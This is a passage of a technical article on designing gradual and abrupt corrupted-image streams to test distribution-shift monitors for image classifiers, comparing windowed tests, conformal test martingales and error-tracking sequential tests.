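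The usual benchmark for abrupt shifts, Concatenated ImageNet-C, presents the 15 corruptions in sequence at severity 5, with 50,000 images of each and no transitions between them. The table below gives the average accuracy (%) of an ordinary ResNet-50 and of four adaptation methods applied to it.

| Method | Abrupt benchmark | Smooth, easy | Smooth, medium | Smooth, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
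| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA adjusts the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident, skipping images on which it is very unsure. On the abrupt benchmark, it more than doubles the accuracy of the unadapted network. On the medium smooth streams, its accuracy ends up at 1.1%, far worse than with no adaptation, which Press and colleagues call a collapse. CoTTA, which learns from averaged predictions and regularly restores a few original parameters, also appears stable on the abrupt benchmark but collapses on the smooth one. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. It doesn't collapse on the smooth streams, but with a Vision Transformer, a different network design, its accuracy on the medium streams is 38.5%, compared with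 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb resets ETA to the original network after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

The comparison doesn't show that smoothness itself breaks methods that cope with abrupt change, because the streams differ in other ways. The smooth streams are ten times as long, which gives errors more time to build up, and most of their images combine two corruptions. Average difficulty is similar on the abrupt and medium streams, where the unadapted network scores 18.0% and 17.3%, but on the abrupt benchmark difficulty varies widely from one corruption to the next. ETA's results also suggest that smoothness isn't enough to cause failure, since ETA stays above the unadapted network on the easy streams, which are just as smooth and long.

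Later work has used the benchmark mainly as a long-run test. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, report a 44% relative improvement over the previous best result on the hard streams. In another test, they cycled 20 times through four corruptions on which the original model scores below 10%, with no smooth transitions, because they expected this to also cause collapse. Shuffling the order of the settings in one of the 7.5-million-image streams would test smoothness directly, because it would remove the smooth transitions while keeping the length, images and average difficulty the same.

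The benchmark's main virtue is that it keeps the classifier's accuracy roughly constant, but this makes it unsuitable for testing monitors because there is no decline to detect. A tester could keep the table of measured accuracies and replace the constant target with a falling one, starting from clean images and letting both severities rise. The planned decline would again hold only for the classifier used for calibration. For example, on the medium streams, which were built to hold ResNet-50 at 17% accuracy, the unadapted Vision Transformer scores 42%.

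The unaltered streams can still be used to test for false alarms. If the reference set comes from the beginning of such a stream, the images keep changing but accuracy stays the same, so an accuracy monitor should not raise an alarm. A target accuracy above 34% would make the test more realistic, because few operators would keep a classifier that is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

### Five matched streams

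Comparing a monitor's response to slow and sudden decline requires streams that differ in little else. The five streams in the table below are built from the same photographs and cover the main comparisons. Each begins with the same clean phase, followed by 50,000 images from the worked example. "Extra errors" are mistakes beyond those the classifier would have made on clean images.

| Stream | The 50,000 images after the clean phase | Expected extra errors |
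|---|---|---|
| Gradual | accuracy falls evenly from 76% to 26% | 12,500 |
| Abrupt, same end | severity 5 from the first image | 25,000 |
| Abrupt, same harm | 25,000 clean images, then severity 5 | 12,500 |
| Clean | severity 0 throughout | 0 |
| Harmless shift | a visible change that costs at most 1 point | at most 500 |

The same-end stream starts shifting at the same moment as the gradual one and ends with identical images, but its abrupt shift does twice as much total damage along the way. A faster alarm on the same-end stream may therefore only reflect the stronger evidence available from the start.

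The same-harm stream removes that difference in total. Let N be the number of images after the clean phase, L the full loss of accuracy and E the number of extra errors in the gradual stream. A full-size step after k images causes L · (N − k) extra errors, and setting this equal to E gives

k = N − E / L.

For an even decline, the average loss is L/2, so E = L · N/2 and the step belongs at the midpoint. For other declines, the step belongs elsewhere. If severity rises evenly in the example, the total is 9,900 extra errors, and the step moves to image 30,200.

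Delaying the step means the monitor processes 25,000 more clean images before the shift, and some monitors become harder to trigger after a long quiet period. Another way to equalise the harm is to apply a half-size step at the start. In the example, this means a constant accuracy of 51%, or severity 3.29, for all 50,000 images. This stream matches the gradual one in starting point and total harm, but not in its final images. No single abrupt stream can match all three, so it is worth running more than one.

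Streams with the same total can still differ in the harm done by the time of an alarm. In the gradual stream, the classifier makes only about 125 extra errors before its loss reaches a tolerance of 5 points. After an abrupt step to severity 5, it makes that many within 250 images.

The clean stream shows how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. It should be as long as each of the other streams, including their clean phase, because a monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer stream.

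The harmless-shift stream exposes a monitor that reacts to any change in the images. Such a monitor would detect every damaging shift promptly and look excellent on the other four streams. *VLM-RobustBench* calls a corruption benign if it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is a reasonable limit here too, provided the tolerance is larger than that. In the worked example, the loss reaches one point at severity 0.17, where hardly anyone would notice a difference in the images, so another corruption with a flatter accuracy curve would make a better harmless shift. Brightness is a natural candidate for ResNet-50, and its accuracy curve shows how severe the tester can make the shift without exceeding the limit.

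How a shift looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does, so the tester has to measure the loss for the classifier under test. In *VLM-RobustBench*, trivial changes such as flipping the image or inverting its colours were among the more damaging. On one set of questions, they caused as many losses of over 10 points as the medium-strength corruptions did, although the benchmark included far fewer of the trivial changes. Building the harmless shift in both gradual and abrupt versions is also useful, since a monitor may ignore one and react to the other.

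### Rising severity and rising share

The gradual stream above is incremental. In an alternating gradual stream, the tester corrupts some of the images at full strength, leaves the rest clean, and raises the corrupted share from 0 to 1 over time. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) used a fixed share to study a classifier's mistakes, adding Gaussian noise to half of the ImageNet test images.

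Planning is easier with a rising share because only two points of the accuracy curve matter. If a share a of the images has severity 5 and the rest are clean, expected accuracy is

(1 − a) · A₀ + a · A₅,

where A₀ and A₅ are the accuracies on clean images and at severity 5. In the example this is 76 − 50a per cent. A loss of 10 points per 10,000 images requires the share to grow by 0.2 over the same number of images, whatever the curve looks like in between.

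The two designs can therefore have the same expected accuracy at every point but contain very different images. After 10,000 images, the rising-severity stream has every image at severity 1.67, while the rising-share stream has a fifth of its images at severity 5 and the rest uncorrupted. The contrast is sharpest near the beginning, where the first 1,000 images after the clean phase include about ten heavily corrupted ones in the rising-share stream but none above severity 0.17 in the rising-severity stream.

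A monitor that uses only whether each prediction was right or wrong can't distinguish the two streams. When the photographs are in random order and an independent random draw decides which to corrupt, the chance of an error at any given position is the same in both streams. The monitor's detection delays should therefore differ only by chance, and a larger difference probably means there is a mistake in the schedule or the calibration. Monitors that use images, internal features or confidence scores may respond quite differently to the two streams. An average score could move by similar amounts in both, while a count of extreme scores would rise much sooner in the rising-share stream.

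The choice should match the failure the operator expects. If cameras in a fleet fail one by one while each also deteriorates slowly, the tester can raise share and severity together and use the curve to work out the combined loss.

### Photographs, class balance and random seeds

The calibration images, the reference set and the stream should have no photographs in common. If clean pictures from the reference set reappeared in the clean phase, the monitor would compare some images with themselves and raise unrealistically few false alarms. A schedule calibrated on the stream's own photographs would fit their chance variations, so accuracy would match the plan more closely than it could on new data. None of the three sets should include ImageNet's training images, because the classifier was trained on them and is unusually accurate on them.

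ImageNet has only 50,000 validation images. If calibration uses 5,000 and the reference set uses another 5,000, the stream is left with 40,000, but the worked example needs 50,000 for the decline alone. Doubling the speed of the decline to 10 points per 5,000 images shortens it to 25,000 images and leaves 15,000 for a clean phase.

A slower decline means reusing photographs. Press and colleagues did this with random crops and flips, which vary the pictures but don't make them independent. A photograph that is hard for the classifier is still hard when it is reused, but many monitors' false-alarm rates are set on the assumption that each image is drawn independently. Koebler and colleagues avoided repetition in their test with handwritten digits by drawing a separate set of 200 images for each of the 20 steps. However, accuracy measured on only 200 images is imprecise, with a standard error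 of about 3 points when the true value is 70%.

The clean phase has to be long enough to fill any window of recent images that the monitor uses, and then to show whether the monitor raises false alarms. The length of this phase also affects detection. If a monitor averages errors over the whole stream, 1,000 images with a 50-point drop in accuracy would raise its average by 25 points after 1,000 clean images, but by only about 4.5 points after 10,000. Testing at least two lengths, and varying exactly when the decline starts between runs, keeps a result from depending on a single choice of timing.

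The mix of classes must stay the same throughout the stream. ImageNet's validation images are often stored in one folder per class, so reading the folders in order would produce a stream that shows all of one class, then all of the next. Monitors would react to those changes before any corruption began. Accuracy would also depart from the planned decline, because the measured curve is an average over all classes and corruption lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others.

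Shuffling the photographs solves this. But forcing every block of 1,000 images to contain exactly one picture of each class would make the blocks vary less than random samples do, so the clean stream would give too few false alarms.

Within a run, all five streams should use the same photographs in the same order, and each photograph should have the same random seed in every stream. For the next run, the tester changes both the order and the seeds, for instance by computing each seed from the photograph's number and the run number.

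Continually Changing Corruptions uses three random orders, which is enough to compare average accuracies over millions of images but too few to measure how often a monitor errs. If a monitor's actual false-alarm rate is 5% per stream, an estimate from 100 independent runs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Runs that reshuffle the same 40,000 photographs are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

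Before running any monitor, the tester should use the labels to compare each stream's actual accuracy with the plan. In blocks of 1,000 images, differences of up to about 3 percentage points can be expected by chance. If accuracy stays above or below the plan for several blocks in a row, the calibration images were probably processed differently from the stream images, or the curve needs more points in that range.

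## How monitors that compare distributions respond to slow change

The age of the reference set largely determines how a monitor that compares distributions responds to a slow decline. If the reference is continually updated from the stream, it deteriorates too, and its difference from the current data may never become large enough to trigger an alarm. The difference keeps growing when the reference is fixed, but any chance error in that reference is permanent.

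### A windowed test with a moving or a fixed reference

The simplest monitor of this kind computes one score per image, such as the entropy of the classifier's prediction. It averages the scores of the latest n images, subtracts the average of n reference scores and divides by the standard error of the difference, σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. It raises an alarm if the result is above 3 or below −3.

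A moving reference consists of the n images just before the current window. A fixed reference consists of n clean images from the start of deployment. Moving references are convenient because nobody has to certify a clean set, and because seasonal changes don't cause months of alarms.

If the expected score rises by b with each image, then each image in the current window has an expected score nb higher than the image n places earlier, in the moving reference. The expected difference between the windows' mean scores is therefore nb, however long the drift continues.

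If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and drift by 1 in total over 100,000 images, then b = 0.00001. With n = 500, the difference is 0.005 and the standard error is 0.063. Over 200 successive windows, normally distributed scores would produce 0.56 alarms on average, compared with 0.54 on a clean stream. After a sudden shift of 1, the difference reaches about 16 standard errors once the current window has filled with shifted images.

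With a fixed reference, the difference after t images of drift is about b(t − 250), because the middle of the current window is 250 images back. The difference reaches three standard errors, or 0.19, after about 19,000 images.

| Reference (500 images) | Expected alarm after a sudden shift of 1 | Expected alarm after a drift of 1 over 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | about 95 images | none beyond chance |
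| Fixed | about 95 images | about 19,000 images |

Both versions respond to the sudden shift after about 95 images, when roughly a fifth of the current window consists of shifted images. A tester who used only abrupt streams would find no difference in speed between them and might well choose the moving reference for its convenience. But with a moving reference, a monitor tuned on abrupt shifts can miss a slow decline. Larger windows help, but they involve a tradeoff that is part of tuning the monitor. The same arithmetic applies to other statistics, because detection depends on how far the stream has drifted since the reference images arrived.

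The monitor with the fixed reference detects the drift, but perhaps too late. If accuracy falls evenly by 50 percentage points over the 100,000 images, the loss reaches a tolerance of 5 points after 10,000 images. The alarm comes about 9,000 images later, when accuracy has fallen by almost 10 points. Enlarging the reference to 5,000 images brings the alarm forward to about 14,300 images. Even an unlimited reference would bring it forward only to about 13,700, because the current window still has 500 images.

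A fixed reference can also skew every comparison in the same direction for months. If its 500 images happen to average two standard errors too low, about one clean window in 80 triggers an upward alarm. With a fresh reference for each window, the rate would be one in 370, counting alarms in both directions.

### Betting that the scores have changed

A windowed test will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and it discards evidence older than its windows. A conformal test martingale avoids both problems by treating monitoring as an imaginary betting game. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard version, which has three steps.

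The monitor ranks each new score within a pool of earlier ones. Let p be the share of the pool at or below the new score, with ties broken at random. If the distribution of scores has not changed, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 and averages ½.

Second, an imaginary bettor with a starting wealth of 1 bets on p before each image arrives. The bettor chooses a number η between −2 and 2, using only past values of p, and wealth M then changes according to

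M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + η_t (p_t − ½)).

A positive η is a bet that scores will rise. With η = 0.5, a p of 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a p of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.85. On an unchanged stream, the expected factor is 1 for every η, so no strategy increases wealth on average.

Third, the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth in a fair game ever reaches this level is at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20, and an unchanged stream has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, however long it runs. For a stream of known length, *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses simulation to set the alarm level, which can then be lower than 1/α.

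Wealth carries over from image to image, so many small gains can add up. If the average p exceeds ½ by δ, a small bet of size η increases expected log-wealth by about ηδ − η²/24 per image, since p has a variance of 1/12. The best bet is η = 12δ, which increases expected log-wealth by about 6δ² per image. For normally distributed scores that have shifted by μ standard deviations, δ is about 0.28μ, so the increase is about 0.48μ² per image.

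In the worked example μ = bt, log-wealth after t images is about 0.16b²t³ and reaches ln 20, about 3.0, after roughly 5,700 images. By then the average score has moved by 0.057 standard deviations and accuracy has fallen by about 3 points, which is within the tolerance. Slow decline gives a monitor time to gather evidence, and a martingale can in principle use that time far better than a windowed test.

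The bettor in this calculation performs unrealistically well because it knows the exact distribution of clean scores and the size of the drift at every moment. Real monitors have to estimate both.

### Shifted images in the comparison pool

A standard conformal test martingale adds every new score to the pool it compares later scores against. After a change, shifted scores enter the pool and later ones no longer stand out. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

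If a sudden shift of one standard deviation follows a pool of 1,000 clean scores, the average p is 0.76 at first. Once 1,000 shifted images have joined the pool, half of it has shifted and the average p is down to 0.63. After 9,000 it is 0.53, so close to the no-shift average of 0.5 that further bets gain almost nothing. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 such martingales on a change in the mix of classes that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction raised an alarm, even when the change came some way into deployment.

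Contamination does less damage on a steady drift, because the pool lags behind the stream. If the pool held m clean scores when the drift began, the gap between the newest score and the pool average after t images is

bt · (m + t/2) / (m + t).

The first factor is the full drift and the second is always at least one half, so the growing pool hides at most half of a steady drift. A moving window hides nearly all of it. For the ideal bettor in the worked example, the alarm comes after 5,700 to 9,100 images, depending on m.

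The evidence does eventually stop accumulating if the decline levels off. If a lens fogs for a month and then stays moderately foggy, the growing pool takes in more foggy images and comes to resemble the new ones. If wealth hasn't reached the alarm level by then, it may never reach it.

### A fixed reference and the price of its errors

Shaer and colleagues remove contamination by ranking every new score within a fixed reference set. This creates the problem already met with the windowed test. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, p is slightly too high on every later image, and a bettor could grow rich on a clean stream. Their method therefore taxes every bet. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the factor becomes

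1 + κ (η (p − ½) − |η| ε),

where κ is a scaling constant, η now lies between −1 and 1, and ε is the penalty. A common choice is

ε = √(ln(2/δ₀) / (2n)),

where n is the size of the reference set and δ₀ is the accepted probability that its errors exceed ε. A bet makes money on average only if the average p differs from ½ by more than ε.

The penalty has little effect after a severe sudden shift. With 1,000 reference images and δ₀ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, and an average p of 0.76 is far above it. During a slow drift, the average stays below ε for a long time before exceeding it. The table applies the formula to the worked example, assuming normally distributed scores.

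| Reference images | Penalty ε | Shift at which a bet starts to pay (standard deviations) | Images of drift before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 | 49,000 |
| 250 | 0.086 | 0.31 | 31,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 7,600 |

With 1,000 reference images, the 5-point tolerance is exceeded about 5,000 images before any bet becomes profitable. Even the ideal bettor needs another 5,700 images after bets become profitable, so the alarm comes after about 21,000 images in total. This is later than the ideal result for a contaminated pool and slightly later than the windowed test with a fixed reference, although that test has a much weaker guarantee against false alarms.

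The penalty is this large because it has to cover the error at every point of the distribution at once. For these bets, only the error in the average of p matters, and it is typically about 0.009 for 1,000 reference images, roughly a fifth of ε.

### Long clean phases and the restarting bettor

A bettor also has to learn how much to bet. The method of Shaer and colleagues uses the online Newton step, which adjusts η after each image and makes smaller adjustments as it sees more images. After thousands of clean images, η is close to zero and moves away slowly. The method also sets bets below a chosen size to zero, which protects wealth during the clean phase. On a slow drift, this setting discards the small bets that are right at first.

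Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many bettors, with one starting at each image. Each bettor holds its share in cash until it starts, then spreads it over all possible constant bets, so that the successful bets come to hold most of its money. A bettor who starts just after a shift has lost nothing during the clean phase. Since the shares add up to 1, the guarantee against false alarms still holds. Later bettors get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough that detection delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the clean phase.

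The image experiment used a Vision Transformer and the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5. Testing each corruption on ten random splits of the ImageNet validation images gave 150 runs per setting, and each run continued for 2,000 corrupted images. The table gives the median number of corrupted images before the alarm for runs with 1,000 reference images.

| Clean images before the shift | Restarting bettor | Earlier fixed-reference method | Growing pool |
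|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from a warm-up of about 50 images, during which the two older methods place no bets. The gap in the last row reflects a real difference between the methods. Within 100 images of the shift, the restarting bettor had detected 82% of the corruptions and the older methods had detected none. The median delay varied by type of corruption, from 31 images for weather to 130.5 for the digital group.

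To test gradual change, Liu and colleagues used synthetic scores with a standard deviation of 1, whose average began to rise after a clean phase. The next table gives median delays over 100 runs, after 4,000 clean scores. For the drifts, the figure in brackets is how many standard deviations the average had moved by the time of the alarm, calculated from the delay and the drift's speed.

| Change in the average score | Restarting bettor | Earlier fixed-reference method | Growing pool |
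|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift of 1 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Drift of 1.5 per 100 images | 88 (1.3) | 179 (2.7) | 197 (3.0) |
| Drift of 3 per 100 images | 60 (1.8) | 142 (4.3) | 161 (4.8) |
| Drift of 5 per 100 images | 47 (2.4) | 126 (6.3) | 146 (7.3) |

Each method needed more images to raise an alarm when the drift was slower, but the score had moved less by then, so slower drift was easier to detect by that measure. The length of the clean phase also mattered a great deal. Without a clean phase, all three methods needed between 64 and 67 images to detect the slowest drift.

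This pattern may not hold for a lens that fogs over months, because even the slowest drift tested is 1,500 times as fast as the one in the worked example. The gradual test used 2,000 reference scores and δ₀ = 0.1, which makes the penalty 0.027. A drift of 1.5 per 100 images exceeds that penalty after about seven images, while the drift in the worked example takes about 9,700. The published test therefore provides almost no evidence about the period in which a slow decline is hardest to detect.

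The bound on detection delay assumes that the scores jump to one new distribution and stay there, and Liu and colleagues list gradual change among the cases that it doesn't directly cover. In their synthetic tests, one competitor knew when the shift began and used the constant bet that would earn the most by the end of the stream. Even so, on the slowest drift with no clean phase, its median delay was 76 images, compared with 65 for the restarting bettor, because the best bet for the whole stream was too large for the mild shift at the beginning.

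A weaker guarantee does carry over, because it holds for any sequence of scores. It limits how far the restarting bettor's log-wealth can fall behind that of someone who starts at the best moment and makes the best constant bet. In the worked example with 1,000 reference images, this limit is about 24, eight times the 3.0 needed to raise the alarm. If the bettor falls behind by the full limit, the estimated alarm moves from about 21,000 images to about 28,000, when accuracy has fallen by about 14 points. The limit is a worst case, so a real monitor could well be faster, and a run on a slow ImageNet-C stream would show by how much.

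### Weak shifts and small reference sets

A slow decline begins as a weak shift, so tests at low severity are informative about its early stage even if the severity stays constant. Small reference sets also make shifts harder to detect, but they do so by raising the penalty rather than lowering the signal.

With only 100 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the restarting bettor of Liu and colleagues detected 92% of the severity 5 corruptions within 2,000 images, and the earlier fixed-reference method detected 91%. The growing pool detected all of them. The two fixed-reference methods often missed brightness changes, which moved the scores by less than the penalty. The growing pool has no penalty, and it had gained thousands of clean scores before the shift. Missing a brightness change may matter little, since this corruption reduces ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly,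 but the fixed-reference methods would also miss the early part of any slow decline.

Kuang and Xia found a way to use a fixed reference without the penalty, in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next score falls into gap j is exactly

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

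where N_j is the number of earlier stream scores in that gap and t is the position of the new image in the stream. Gaps that have already received many scores are probably wide, so another score there is no surprise. The bettor plays against these probabilities, which already allow for chance errors in the reference.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10-C with the entropy of a small network's predictions, using all 15 corruptions and ten random splits. The streams had no clean phase. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect 80% of the severity 5 shifts.

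| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rank martingale | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Growing pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference with penalty | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The penalties in the last row are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.19, while the average p can differ from ½ by at most 0.5. With penalties this large, even the strongest corruption is a weak shift for the penalised method. Kuang and Xia repeated the test at severities 1 to 4 and published the detection curves. Together, the runs resemble snapshots of a decline, but they leave out the evidence a monitor would have gathered between one severity and the next.

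The gain was smaller on fast synthetic drifts. With 1,000 reference scores and drifts of 1.5 to 5 standard deviations per 100 images, the new method reached 80% detection after 33 to 68 images, 10–12% sooner than the penalised method.

Even without the penalty, the expected signal after a sudden shift at the start of the stream shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), because the shifted scores soon make their own gaps look wide. With n = 50 reference images, a tenth of the signal remains after t = 460 images. This is another form of contamination, and under steady drift it again hides at most half of the change.

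Kuang and Xia also prove a ceiling for every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for any distribution of scores. If normally distributed scores have shifted by μ standard deviations from the first image of the stream, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most

Φ(√n · |μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.05, n = 50 and a shift of 0.2, this is 41%, even on an infinite stream. With 1,000 reference images, a shift half as large has a ceiling of 94%. An endless stream reveals the new distribution perfectly but adds nothing to what the monitor knows about the old one. Someone who installs a monitor after the lens has begun to fog, with a few dozen old images for reference, may therefore never get an alarm. A long clean phase supplies further images from the old distribution and eases this limit.

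The bets described so far are all on scores moving up or down, so they could miss a slow decline in which some scores rise while others fall, because the average p stays at ½. In a synthetic test where only the spread of the scores changed, by a factor of 1.5, the methods that bet on direction detected almost no cases within 1,000 images. A version that bet on scores moving away from the middle of the reference detected nearly every case. Running both versions, each with half the starting wealth, delayed detection by only two or three images on the synthetic drifts.

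The penalised method also assumes that scores rarely tie. On a stream of zeros and ones whose distribution did not change, the published code raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. Coarsely rounded confidence scores could cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Adaptation that can absorb a decline

Some monitors are designed to adjust to mild shifts, which spares the operator needless alarms. The method in *WATCH* runs two martingales at once, one that tracks only the images and one that uses correct labels to track how badly each prediction fits. When the image martingale reaches a set level, the method starts reweighting its reference data. A small network estimates how much more common each kind of image has become, and reference images of that kind count for more in the ranking. The method updates these weights with every new image.

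Prinster and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with brightness changes, comparing the adaptive martingale with an ordinary one. In the mildest run, more than half the images were clean and the rest had severity 1. The ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm, but the adaptive one didn't. With 40% clean images and the rest at severity 3, the adaptive martingale's wealth rose, but not enough to raise an alarm. With 30% clean images and the rest at severity 5, it raised an alarm. The mix stayed the same within each run, so each run again tested a fixed level of shift.

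Such adaptation can absorb part of a slow decline, by design. The bettor bets against the joint assumption that P(Y | X) is unchanged and the weights are correct. A pure covariate shift with accurate weights satisfies this assumption, however much accuracy the classifier loses. For example, if blurred images are harder to classify and the reference data contain some, giving them more weight raises the monitor's expected error rate. The observed errors then match that rate, so the bettor earns nothing.

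Weights can make images already in the reference data count for more, but they can't supply images blurrier than any in the set. Once the stream contains blurrier images than that, the weighted ranks should stop being uniform and wealth can grow. A slow decline may raise this limit, because new images join the reference data until adaptation begins. Thousands of mildly degraded images might be added during a slow decline, whereas few degraded images are added after an abrupt shift before the first martingale responds. The reference data stay fixed once adaptation begins, so a decline that continues should still lead to an alarm eventually, but possibly long after accuracy has left the tolerance.

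An operator can reduce this risk by also checking the first martingale, which detects changes in the images even when the second raises no alarm. *WATCH* uses the two together this way to diagnose the cause of an alarm. Nobody appears to have run the method on a slowly worsening image stream. The matched gradual and abrupt streams would be a good test of it, provided the tester records accuracy alongside the wealth of both martingales.

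### A moving average on smoothly changing streams

The drift detector in *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) has a moving reference and has been run on smoothly changing images. *RDumb++* uses it to decide when to reset the adapting classifier, whereas RDumb resets at fixed intervals.

The detector keeps exponential moving averages of the mean and variance of the prediction entropy, giving recent images the most weight. It fires when the current entropy is more than k standard deviations from the moving mean. Of the three values of k tried, 2.5 worked best. A second version tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from a reference prediction and standardises it in the same way.

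If each new image has weight w in the moving average, the average lags about 1/w images behind the stream. With w = 0.01, the drift in the worked example would put the average 0.001 standard deviations behind the stream, compared with a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations. The detector would therefore fire almost exactly as often as it does on an unchanging stream. For normally distributed scores, that is about one image in 80, which is far too often if an operator has to respond but tolerable if the only consequence is a reset.

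Mishra ran the method on the medium version of Continually Changing Corruptions, using three streams of one million images at each speed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Full" means a complete return to the original parameters, and "soft" means a partial return.

| Method | 1,000 images per step (fastest) | 2,000 images per step | 5,000 images per step (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
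| RDumb, fixed intervals | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Entropy detector, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Divergence detector, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Divergence detector, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 |

The entropy detector's advantage over resetting at fixed intervals shrinks from 5.7 points on the fastest streams to 0.5 on the slowest. This would be expected with a moving reference, but fixed intervals may also work better when the images change slowly. On the slowest streams, the soft-reset version of the divergence detector did worse than resetting at fixed intervals, although Mishra suggests that the detector captures slower shifts and that this version copes well with gradual drift.

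The results don't include detection delays, and the streams have no planned decline. The detector uses the entropy of a classifier that is changing its own parameters, so it can fire because the adaptation has gone wrong, even when the images have barely changed. That is useful for deciding when to reset. To find out whether the detector would also detect a slowly fogging lens, a tester would have to switch off the adaptation and log every firing on a gradual stream and a clean one.

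## How monitors that track errors respond to slow change

Monitors that check predictions against correct labels measure lost accuracy directly, so they can ignore image changes that don't reduce it. The standard test of this kind still reacts late to a slow decline, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. A long clean phase can keep that average low for thousands of images after current accuracy has become unacceptable.

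### Harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the same collection. Some digits had motion blur, some had a zigzag line drawn over them, and some were moved in a random direction. Only the moved digits consistently raised the network's error by more than the 10% tolerance, though a person would probably find them the easiest to read. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. A monitor that compares pixels could easily have raised an alarm for all three corruptions.

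Harm also depends on how the operator uses the classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, the same researchers monitored a network that returns a list of candidate labels, built to omit the correct label for at most 10% of clean images. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the test. Lowering the 10% limit to 5% made the lists longer, and the same fog did less damage. All of these streams kept the corruption at a fixed strength, so they don't show how the test responds to a slow decline.

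An appendix to the paper varies the speed of drift. It uses conformal test martingales, which measure evidence that new scores differ from earlier ones. The scores depend on the correct labels. The data come from two overlapping classes, and the classifier is optimal when class 1 makes up 25% of the data. Each drift changes class 1's share.

| Drift | Share of class 1 | Speed | Consistently detected? |
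|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, harmless | 10% to 45% | 5 points per 75 observations | no |
| Slow, harmful | 50% to 85% | 5 points per 75 observations | no |
| Sharp, harmful | 10% to 90% | 20 points per 150 observations | yes |

This result doesn't establish that slow decline escapes detection, because either the size or the speed of the sharp drift could explain it. The sharp drift is only twice as fast per observation as the slow ones, and it covers more than twice the distance. A more secure finding is that the two slow drifts produced similar betting records even though only one did serious harm, so an operator could not have told from the records which one mattered.

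### A sequential test for increased error

The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas starts from the source error R_S, the classifier's true error rate on clean images. The developers estimate it once from n labelled images and add a margin, which gives an upper bound U that is at least R_S with probability 1 − δ_S. During deployment, the monitor averages the errors on all images labelled so far and subtracts a margin, which gives a lower bound L_t after t images. It raises an alarm as soon as

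L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance.

The monitor calculates U only once, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives a margin of

√(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n)),

which is 4.3 percentage points for n = 1,000 and δ_S = 0.025. Bounds that take the variance of the errors into account can be much tighter. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 labelled observations gave a margin of about 2.5 points.

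The lower bound has to meet a stricter requirement because the monitor checks it after every image, and a single failure can cause a false alarm. The paper tests an ordinary bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound met that target when the researchers checked it once per run, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%. A confidence sequence solves this by using margins wide enough that the probability of the bound ever failing is at most δ_T.

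The resulting guarantee concerns the running error,

R̄_t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t,

where R_i is the probability of an error on image i. If the running error never exceeds R_S + ε, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

The guarantee holds even if the images drift, because the probabilities R_i can all differ as long as the images are independent. Some of the tightest confidence sequences assume a constant error rate, so for drifting data the paper uses the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the rate to change. In one simulation, the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase in running error.

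### What averaging does to a slow decline

Suppose a classifier's error rises linearly by 20 percentage points over 10,000 images, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points. After t images, the error has risen by 0.002t points, so it reaches the tolerance at t = 2,500.

If monitoring starts when the decline does, the increase in running error is half the increase in current error, or 0.001t points. This increase passes the tolerance after 5,000 images, when the current error has already risen by 10 points.

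A clean phase of m images before the decline dilutes the average further. The increase in running error is then

0.001t² / (m + t).

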